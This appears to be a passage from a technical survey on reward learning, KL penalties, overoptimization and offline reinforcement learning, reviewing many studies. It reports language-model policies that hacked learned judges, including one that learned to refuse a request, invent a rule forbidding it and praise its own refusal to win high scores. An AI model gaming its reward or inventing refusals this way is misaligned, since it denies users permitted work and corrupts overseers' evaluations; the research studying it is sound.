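The larger obstacle is that the exact method, like Solomonoff induction, is impossible to run, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. Training several clones and taking the lowest probability among them might be a start. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the guarantee requires at least one clone to be right and all of them might share a mistake.

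### Errors in what the demonstrator does often

Even a perfect reference can't help if the learned reward is wrong about common behavior. Suppose drivers roll through 30% of stop signs, and the learned reward favors rolling by one point because it saves time. A support constraint or a quantilizer with $q = 0.3$ lets the policy roll through every sign. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, the policy rolls through 54% of them. Only a constraint that makes the policy copy the demonstrator would keep the rate at 30%, and none would bring it lower.

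If the learned reward gives good and bad behavior the same score, optimizing it with a KL penalty of any strength leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as under the reference policy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, apply this to *verifiers*, programs that reward a language model for a correct answer but sometimes accept a wrong one. At the KL optimum, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is the same for every $\beta$.

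Real training can do better or worse than this. Li and colleagues trained a very small network on single-digit multiplication, with a hand-written verifier that accepted one planted wrong answer for each of 64 problems. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a penalty cut this share to 2.5%. The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the verifier rejects an answer on one problem, the network becomes less likely to give it on others.

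A KL penalty removed this benefit. At $\beta = 0.3$, the share of wrong answers stayed at its original level, and the network's accuracy was 82%, compared with 98% without the penalty.

When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, nothing in training discouraged that answer. At a higher learning rate, its share of the rewarded answers rose by 60 percentage points, and it rose in all ten runs. A penalty that pulls the policy back toward the reference should help in that case. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference has a better mix of right and wrong answers than training would reach without the penalty. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, so the result is stronger evidence about a mechanism than about large models.

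### The overoptimization curve

Much of the discussion of closeness and exploitation in language models goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to measure how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. The learned rewards therefore came from preferences, although the reference policies were trained to imitate human demonstrations.

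Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. The gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where best-of-$n$ means drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest learned reward. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gold reward rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 draws and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

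The formulas also give the point where exploitation begins, if they hold that far. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, the policy falls below the reference at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is about 7.4. A policy can therefore lose much of its gain before it counts as exploiting the reward.

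Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so a policy could be optimized further against them before its true reward fell. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than the other method for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other.

Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of various strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far a policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward without a measurable gain in gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

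A penalty that works like early stopping can prevent exploitation if it stops optimization before the true reward drops too far. But it doesn't make the policy better at a given distance from the demonstrator.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and that the same curve used for reinforcement learning fits these methods. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward.

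These curves are hard to reconcile with the light-tailed theorem, which implies that true reward should keep growing. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, as in their counterexample. They also say that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy tails.

### How much data a KL budget needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their simplified model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given question. For a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

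$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ is the familiar KL limit. The other part arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about the rest. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared answers, and the largest of $n$ normal values is only about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average.

The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by only about 2.3 nats, and moving the policy beyond that budget adds risk without increasing the possible gain.

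To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain in gold reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in some cases, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training new policies. Demonstrations carry different information from comparisons, so the formula doesn't give a budget for inverse reinforcement learning.

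### Recent tests of KL penalties in language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how well KL penalties work. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the standard penalty as a significant protection against exploitation that also restricts what the policy can learn, which can lower its performance.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found much less protection. They trained judge models to score answers as a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, would, then used the judges' scores as rewards for training other models. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy eventually exploited them. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this, and adding a KL penalty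 did not prevent it.

gpt-oss-120b also gave high ratings to the policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring. But when the researchers read one such policy's answers, they found that it had learned to refuse a request, invent a rule that prohibited it, and then praise its own refusal, which fooled gpt-oss-120b as well as the judge. They trained these policies without a KL penalty by default, so the result doesn't show whether closeness would have helped. It does show that a study can miss exploitation when it uses another model in place of the true reward.

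Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report cases where a KL penalty helped a great deal. They compared it with *gradient regularization*, which penalizes the policy when small changes to its parameters would sharply change the learned reward, but doesn't keep the policy near a reference. They expect the learned reward to be more accurate where it changes gradually. The table gives accuracy for the mathematics tasks and the win rate against a reference answer for general instructions.

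| Task and source of reward | Model size (billions) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, hand-written rule | 1.5 | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, hand-written rule | 0.5 | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
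| General instructions, learned preferences | 3 | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The first row shows a clear case of exploitation. Training without a KL penalty reduced accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with one raised it to 55.5%. There was less to exploit when a fixed rule checked the answers. The penalty then made no difference to the larger model, and the smaller model did worse with it. Ackermann and colleagues note that some developers of recent language models have dropped the penalty for such rewards.

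Differences in penalty strength may partly explain the conflicting results. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength for each method. If the penalty mostly determines where a policy stops on the overoptimization curve, a penalty that is too weak for a particular judge will let the policy go past the peak. But gradient regularization did better than even the tuned KL penalty in every row.

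Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) correct the reward during training instead, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on a preference reward model alone kept raising its score, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Their method has a language model read the policy's answers from time to time and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. With these penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better benchmark results. The gains remained even after they retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. This approach needs a second source of judgment about what is good, which a log of demonstrations alone doesn't supply.

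## When does the constrained policy merely copy the demonstrator?

A constraint strong enough to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward may also keep it from improving on the demonstrator. Reward learning and reinforcement learning then produce roughly the same policy as behavior cloning would have. This can happen because the penalty outweighs the learned reward, because the reward adds nothing to the demonstrations, or because the log contains almost no alternative actions for the policy to choose from.

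### When the penalty outweighs the reward

The best KL-penalized policy multiplies each action's reference probability by $e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}/Z$. Since $Z$ is an average of the exponentials, it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. So no action's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of

$$e^{(\max \hat r - \min \hat r)/\beta}$$

In the four-action example, the learned rewards range from 0 to 5. At $\beta = 50$ the factor is 1.11, so the policy is practically a clone of the demonstrator. When $\beta$ is large, the gain in true reward is roughly the covariance of the learned and true rewards under the reference policy, divided by $\beta$. The covariance here is 0.316, so the predicted gain is 0.063 at $\beta = 5$ (the actual gain is 0.059) and 0.006 at $\beta = 50$.

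If the learned reward were a hundred times smaller, even $\beta = 2$ would change each probability by at most 2.5%. A designer can detect this near-copying without knowing the true reward by comparing the policy's action probabilities with the clone's.

A support constraint has a similar effect wherever the floor excludes all but one action. In the example, a floor between 0.3 and 0.6 leaves only A.

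### When the reward only restates the demonstrations

Weakening the penalty doesn't stop the policy from copying the demonstrator if the learned reward contains only what the demonstrations already showed. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning produces such a reward when the reward function is flexible enough to fit every habit of the demonstrator.

To see why, write $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ for a policy's discounted entropy, and let $\pi_r$ be the policy that maximizes $J(\pi, r) + \mathcal{H}(\pi)$ for a reward $r$. The method looks for the reward that maximizes

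$$L(r) = J(\pi_E, r) - \max_\pi\big[J(\pi, r) + \mathcal{H}(\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator. Now raise the reward for one state and action slightly. The first term rises in proportion to how often the demonstrator goes there, $\rho_E(s,a)$. The second rises in proportion to how often $\pi_r$ goes there, $\rho_{\pi_r}(s,a)$. The policy $\pi_r$ also shifts a little, but this has no first-order effect, because $\pi_r$ was already at a maximum. At the best reward the two changes must cancel for every state and action, so

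$$\rho_{\pi_r}(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a)$$

Suppose the designer now hands this reward to a reinforcement learning algorithm with the same entropy bonus, in the same environment. The algorithm returns $\pi_r$, whose occupancy measure is the demonstrator's. In each state that the demonstrator visits, the policy's action probabilities are $\rho(s,a)$ divided by its sum over actions, so they are the demonstrator's too. With unlimited data, behavior cloning would have found the same probabilities directly. (CLARE's theorem has the same form, with a mixture of two logs as the target.)

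Watson and colleagues give the more general version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. The policy then only has to match the demonstrator's average for each feature, so its individual actions can differ from the demonstrator's. But if the true reward is also a weighted sum of those features, matching the averages gives the policy the same true reward as the demonstrator.

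The result depends on both steps using the same entropy bonus. With a smaller bonus or a different penalty, the policy moves away from the demonstrator, though this doesn't necessarily improve it.

### Sharpening

Suppose the same log supplies both the reward and the reference policy. For a single decision, the softmax model gives

$$\hat r(a) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) + \text{constant}$$

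where $\alpha$ is the weight on randomness that the model assumes for the demonstrator. Putting this into the formula for the best KL-penalized policy gives

$$\pi^*(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

The result is the demonstrator's own distribution, raised to a power above 1 and rescaled. Common actions become more common and rare ones rarer. Here is the effect in the four-action example, with $\alpha = 1$:

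| Power | $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (demonstrator) | ∞ | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.19 |
| 1.3 | 3.33 | 0.666 | 0.270 | 0.064 | 0.0002 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.021 | 0.000002 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1.03 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Slight sharpening helps a little, because the two rarest actions are also the two worst. Squaring the probabilities already does harm, as the example of coherent soft imitation showed. Strong sharpening always ends with the policy choosing the most common action, so it helps only if that action is good.

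Sharpening reduces a demonstrator's mistakes when they are scattered across many actions, but it reinforces a mistake that most demonstrators make. Suppose a demonstrator takes the right action 60% of the time and makes each of ten different mistakes 4% of the time. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing raises the share of right actions to 96%. If instead 60% of drivers roll through a stop sign and 40% stop, the same operation raises the share who roll through to 69%.

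For a single decision, the designer does not need a reward and could get the same result by raising the clone's probabilities to a power directly. A reward derived from a clone, as in coherent soft imitation, can add something only in tasks with many steps.

### What a separate reward model can still add

If a reward only repackages the data, it is odd that training through a reward model so often works better than fitting a policy directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied this puzzle for language models in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Their data were pairs of texts with a label for the preferred one. An offline method fits the policy directly to these labels. The alternative fits a reward model to the same labels, then has the policy write new texts and learn from the reward model's scores. The new texts add no information about what people prefer, because the reward model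 that scores them was trained only on the original labels.

Their first theorem covers the case where the reward model can represent exactly those rewards that are the log-probability of a text under some policy the network could represent. Fitting a reward is then the same problem as fitting a policy, and the best reward is $\log \mathbb{P}_{\hat\pi}(\xi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that fits the labels best and $\xi$ is a text. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus makes each text's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. That exponential is $\mathbb{P}_{\hat\pi}(\xi)$, which sums to one over all texts, so training returns $\hat\pi$, the same policy that fitting the labels directly would give.

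A related result holds for SPIN, which trains a model to prefer the demonstrated texts to its own. For a linear version of SPIN, the expected update equals that of ordinary cloning. The term that SPIN adds to the cloning update is the average gradient of the model's log-probability over its own samples, which is always zero because the probabilities must sum to one.

In practice, the reward-model approach did better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize online posts, using the same starting checkpoint, preference data and optimizer for both approaches. For the reward-model version, they drew 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the learned reward, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, consistently preferred the results. The gap in win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points and stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data. Applying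 the same step to a policy that had already finished offline training improved it further, with no new human labels.

The gap between the two versions can't come from a better constraint, because both used the same regularizer. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage barely helped, which is evidence against the gap coming from the number of samples alone.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the fitted reward will be fairly simple. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas direct fitting searches all policies. In a maze, for example, learning the reward only requires seeing that paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall beat all others, while learning the policy directly requires examples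 that show which way to turn in every cell.

This predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than producing, and Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. The reward-model version gained about one percentage point at most.
- They scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference. A judge then needs to know the reference text, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out. The reward-model version gained nothing.

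Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence in their tests against this explanation than against the alternatives. They also expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited data, because direct fitting would then determine the policy everywhere.

The reward in these experiments came from preferences, but the same argument has long been made for inverse reinforcement learning, and it shows how to avoid the copying result. That result holds only if the reward is flexible enough to reproduce every habit. A simpler reward can't explain some habits, and the policy that maximizes it will drop them. This is an improvement if the habits are noise. But a reward based only on speed and distance to other cars can't explain why drivers slow down near a school, so the policy would stop slowing down there. The benefit comes from assuming that the demonstrator's goals are simple, so it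 depends on how accurate that assumption is.

Two limits matter for a designer with a fixed log. First, a driving policy needs a model of where its actions lead, while a language model can generate and score new texts without interacting with the outside world. Second, a single decision, as in the four-action example, offers no such advantage, because the reward can be recovered by taking the logarithm of the policy.

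### When the log leaves no choice

If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, a constraint that forbids all other actions leaves only the demonstrator's policy, however good or bad the learned reward is. Demonstrators in real logs are rarely this consistent, but those in several standard benchmarks come close.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, wanted to find datasets on which the quality of a learned reward would matter. They took D4RL datasets and replaced every reward with zero, or with the average reward for the whole dataset. They then trained policies offline and scored them with the original hand-written reward. These are their results for advantage-weighted regression, the method that gives more weight to recorded actions with higher estimated value, averaged over three runs:

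| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

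Removing the reward made little difference on the walking robots but severely hurt performance in the mazes, because the logged agent had traveled to many randomly chosen places and the policy could learn which one was right only from the reward.

When every reward is zero, this algorithm copies the demonstrator in the strict sense. Every value is then zero, so every action has an advantage of zero and a weight of $e^0 = 1$. The weighted loss becomes the ordinary cloning loss, as Shin and colleagues point out.

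A constant reward can still favor some behaviors over others. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a reward of 1 per step favors staying upright. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state with 100 steps left is worth 63 and one with 500 steps left is worth 99. This may be why the average reward did better than a reward of zero on Hopper, although three runs are too few to be sure.

Shin and colleagues also conclude that a trivial reward often gives expert performance on expert data. Their HalfCheetah results don't show this. The policies trained on the expert log scored around 500, while an expert scores about 12,000. All three rewards led to similarly bad policies there.

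### Insensitive to the reward, but better than a clone

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger version of this test and found a result that copying can't explain. They used zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table gives results on Hopper for ATAC, an offline algorithm that trains its value estimates to be unfavorable to the policy wherever the data permit. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

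| Log | Policies in the log | Clone | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On the medium log, a policy trained to do the opposite of the task scored 91.5, compared with 53.3 for the clone. The policies in that log stayed upright for 457 steps on average, and the clone for 541. ATAC with zero reward stayed upright for almost all 1,000 steps.

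A clone imitates the demonstrator one step at a time, while a pessimistic algorithm also accounts for what follows each step. Suppose a robot's demonstrator takes a careful step 98% of the time and a careless one 2% of the time, and the recording stops after a careless step because the robot has fallen. A faithful clone takes careless steps at the same rate, so it has only a 13% chance of surviving 100 steps. A pessimistic algorithm assigns the worst possible value, say −100, to whatever follows the end of a recording. With a discount factor of 0.99 and zero reward, always stepping carefully is worth 0 and a careless step is worth −99. If the reward is instead −0.5 per step, the values are −50 and −99.5, so the robot walks carefully under either reward.

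An online learner with the reversed reward would discover that falling ends the penalties and would fall as soon as possible, but the offline learner never observes that falling ends them.

Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $\tilde r$ be the wrong reward, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for any state and action outside the log's coverage and 0 inside it. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

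$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi, \tilde r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le 0$$

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" uses the term *survival instinct* for the tendency of pessimistic offline algorithms to maximize their given reward among policies that stay within the data indefinitely. A log has a *positive data bias* if, for every wrong reward under consideration, all near-optimal solutions to this constrained problem earn close to the best possible true reward. If such a log also covers what the best policy does, training on any of those wrong rewards produces a policy that is close to the best one.

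The bias often comes from the way people collect data. Operators stop a robot before it breaks something, and a fall ends the episode, so long recordings tend to be good ones. The algorithm therefore gets information about the task from where the recordings stop, and uses it without needing a reward.

Without such a bias, the reward matters again. The medium-replay log mixes many policies, so it contains several ways of staying upright, some much slower than others. Policies trained on it scored 101.5 with the true reward and between 48 and 77 with the wrong ones. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information. On most of its logs, policies trained with wrong rewards did at best about as well as a clone, which again amounts to copying. A stochastic expert who occasionally does something terrible doesn't provide the bias either. In the four-action example,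 the demonstrator sometimes takes D, so D is in the data and an algorithm that only avoids leaving the data could still choose it.

Whether the policy merely copies the demonstrator depends on the algorithm as well as the log. On Hopper's medium log with zero reward, implicit Q-learning scored 53.1, compared with 53.3 for behavior cloning. It extracts its policy by advantage-weighted cloning, so with zero reward it reduces to plain cloning. On Walker2d's medium log, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward, so pessimistic values do not always maintain performance when the reward is uninformative.

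The results depend on the true reward more than they first appear to. Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from the logs used with wrong rewards, so that falling would count as leaving the data. On Hopper's random log, this change alone raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8. They also used the true score to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be for each log and reward, which a designer without the true reward could not have done. None of the wrong rewards came from demonstrations, either.

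The survival instinct can also prevent even the correct reward from producing the right behavior if the log is biased against what the designer wants. Li and colleagues warn, for instance, that it's hard to correct prejudice in recorded decisions by relabeling them with a different reward.

### What a good score says about the learned reward

A constrained policy can therefore score well because its learned reward is good, because it copied good behavior, or because it stayed within a favorable log. Beating a clone doesn't show that the learned reward is good, since ATAC beat one by 41 points on Hopper's medium log with no reward. Methods such as CLARE and Offline ML-IRL also discourage policies from going where the data are thin, so their advantage over cloning on simulated robots might partly reflect that constraint.

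To separate the contribution of the learned reward from that of the constraint, the designer can train the same algorithm on the same log with every reward set to zero, and again with the true reward where a benchmark supplies it. The learned reward is shown to help only if the policy trained on it does clearly better than the one trained on zero reward. Shin and colleagues report figures that allow this comparison for rewards learned from simulated preferences. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The learned rewards come from their best method of choosing which comparisons to ask for.

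| Dataset | Learned reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 94 | 104 | 83 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 103 | 97 | 95 |
| Small maze | 94 | 13 | 10 |
| Medium maze | 86 | −16 | −11 |

The policy trained with the learned reward scored 94 on Hopper, but one trained with a constant reward scored higher, so the result is no evidence that the policy learned anything from the preferences. The lower score of 86 in the medium maze is much stronger evidence, because policies trained without a useful reward did worse than random there. Shin and colleagues ran their main tests only on datasets where policies trained with trivial rewards performed substantially worse.

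Li and colleagues recommend testing with random and reversed rewards as well, and they use the worst of the three scores to measure a dataset's bias. They divide the best achievable score by the difference between it and that worst score. If the best achievable score is 100, Hopper's medium dataset has a bias of about 12 and its medium-replay dataset has a bias of about 2. A dataset with high bias is poorly suited to comparing learned rewards.

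Researchers still use the zero-reward control. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) developed a faster way to learn rewards from a few comparisons and tested it on 12 D4RL datasets. Following Shin and colleagues, they used implicit Q-learning to train policies on the learned rewards, the true reward and zero reward. On most datasets, policies trained on the true reward scored highest and those trained on zero reward scored lowest, so the reward did affect the policy.

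Even so, Zhou and Biyik couldn't use the control to determine which learned reward was best. Their method and its four competitors differed markedly in how well they predicted held-out preferences, but the resulting policies performed about equally well, at or slightly below the level reached with the true reward. They note that earlier work also found only a loose connection between a reward model's fit to its data and the performance of a policy trained on it.

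Outside a benchmark, a designer doesn't have the true reward needed to score the control, but can still train the zero-reward policy and count how often it acts differently from the policy trained on the learned reward. If the two almost always agree, the learned reward has little effect on behavior. Comparing the zero-reward policy with a plain clone then shows whether the algorithm is copying the demonstrator or following the log's own bias.

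## How far can it improve on a suboptimal demonstrator?

In the four-action example, always taking B earns 0.81 more than the demonstrator does. A policy can get 0.14 of this gain with very little knowledge of the task. It drops the two rare actions, C and D, and takes A and B in the demonstrator's proportions, which earns 1.33. The other 0.67 requires knowing that B is better than A, but the demonstrator takes A twice as often as B, which suggests the opposite.

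A policy can drop the demonstrator's mistakes as long as they are rare or scattered, which is also when sharpening a clone helps. Larger improvements need more information. In tasks with many steps, the log may already contain some of it, because different trajectories can be good in different parts. The rest has to come from someone who knows something about which behavior is better.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

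Suppose a log contains two deliveries from a depot to a hospital, and both cross the same bridge.

| Trip | Depot to bridge | Bridge to hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main road, 10 minutes | Through town, 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 2 | Back road, 30 minutes | Ring road, 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

The fastest route, the main road followed by the ring road, takes 20 minutes, but neither driver took it. Combining parts of different trajectories to get such a route is called *stitching*. Cloning only the better trip gives a 40-minute route. A clone of both trips picks a road at random at the depot and again at the bridge, so it takes the fastest route a quarter of the time and averages 45 minutes, the same as the logged trips.

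An algorithm that estimates values finds the fast route by working backward. From the bridge, the ring road takes 10 minutes and the town takes 40, so the best remaining time is 10. The whole trip from the depot therefore takes 20 minutes by the main road and 40 by the back road. A support constraint permits the fast route because, at each choice, a driver took the same road. Under a KL penalty, the route has a divergence of $\log 2$ at each of the two choices, or 1.39 nats in total.

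One round of improvement is not always enough. Suppose a third driver took a country road straight to the hospital in 30 minutes. Weighted cloning that uses the demonstrators' own values estimates that the bridge is 25 minutes from the hospital, the average of 40 and 10. The main road then appears to take 35 minutes, so the policy favors the country road. A second round, starting from a policy that always takes the ring road at the bridge, finds the 20-minute route.

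Stitching works only if the trajectories share a state. If the truck on trip 1 was too tall for the ring road and the log doesn't record its height, the 20-minute route isn't possible. With continuous states, two trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same point, so the algorithm depends on a network to generalize between nearby points. The learned reward also has to be accurate on each segment, since stitching favors segments whose learned reward is too high.

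### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches when the log includes the true reward, so its results show what an offline algorithm can achieve when the reward contains no errors.

They describe a log by a constant $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often that state and action appear in the log. For data from the best policy, $C^*$ is 1. In the four-action example it is $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. Suppose that no trajectory's return exceeds 1, and write $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective length of the task, $|S|$ for the number of states and $N$ for the number of logged steps. Apart from constants and logarithms, the average shortfall from the best policy is at most

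$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

The first term for cloning doesn't shrink with more data, because a clone keeps copying the demonstrator's mistakes, while both terms for offline reinforcement learning do shrink. But when the log comes from the best policy itself, cloning has the better bound, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can do much better than cloning in the worst case. Every method then lacks data on which action is best in states missing from the log.

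A nearly perfect demonstrator leaves more room for improvement if only a few states are critical. A robot reaching for an object can approach it in many ways, but it has to act precisely when it closes its gripper. Reward information lets offline reinforcement learning quickly learn any good-enough action during the approach, while behavioral cloning trains the policy to reproduce the expert's particular movements.

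Noisy data can be more useful than expert data because it also covers what happens after a mistake. The table gives success rates on simulated manipulation tasks, with equal amounts of data in each column. The offline algorithm is conservative Q-learning (CQL), tuned without new trials.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
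| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Without tuning, CQL generally did no better than cloning on expert data. Even the tuned version did worse than cloning on a door-opening task with human demonstrations (79.1% versus 86.3%).

A designer who has to infer the reward can't count on the gains in the last column. Failed attempts were useful there because the true reward marked them as failures. A reward inferred by assuming that all the logged behavior is nearly optimal would credit the failures too.

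### Learning the reward from a ranking

A ranking of the demonstrations can supply some of the missing information. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, developed **T-REX** (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which looks for a reward that explains the ranking instead of one that justifies the demonstrations. If someone ranked trajectory $j$ above trajectory $i$, training raises

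$$\frac{e^{\hat r(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat r(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat r(\tau_j)}}$$

where $\hat r(\tau)$ is the total learned reward along a trajectory. A reward of zero everywhere gives 1/2 for every pair, so it no longer fits the data. In the four-action example, a ranking that placed B above A and D last would supply the missing fact about B and correct the error at D, provided that D appeared in the log.

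A reward that explains a ranking of demonstrations may also be accurate for behavior better than any of them. Suppose three robots traveled 10, 20 and 30 meters, and someone ranked them in that order. A reward for distance explains the ranking and implies that 60 meters would be even better. But if the robots that went further also leaned further forward, a reward for leaning explains the ranking equally well, and a robot that maximized it would fall over.

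T-REX policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration on simulated robots and Atari games. In the robot tests, the rankings came from the simulator's hand-written reward, so they were probably more reliable than a person's. The policies also trained online, with new trials in the simulator.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, work out when a policy trained on a learned reward must outperform the demonstrator. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Write $\mu_k(\pi)$ for the discounted total of feature $k$ under a policy, $e$ for the error in the learned reward, $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward, $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$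 for the learned policy. The learned policy beats the demonstrator if

$$J(\pi^*,R) - J(\pi_E,R) \;>\; \max_k\big|\mu_k(\pi^*)-\mu_k(\hat\pi)\big| + \frac{2\max|e|}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy, and the right side is an upper limit on the learned policy's shortfall. This limit comes from splitting the true reward into the learned reward and the error. Under the learned reward, the gap in return between $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ is a weighted sum of feature differences, which can't exceed the largest difference. The error can add at most $\max|e|/(1-\gamma)$ to one policy's return and subtract at most the same amount from the other's.

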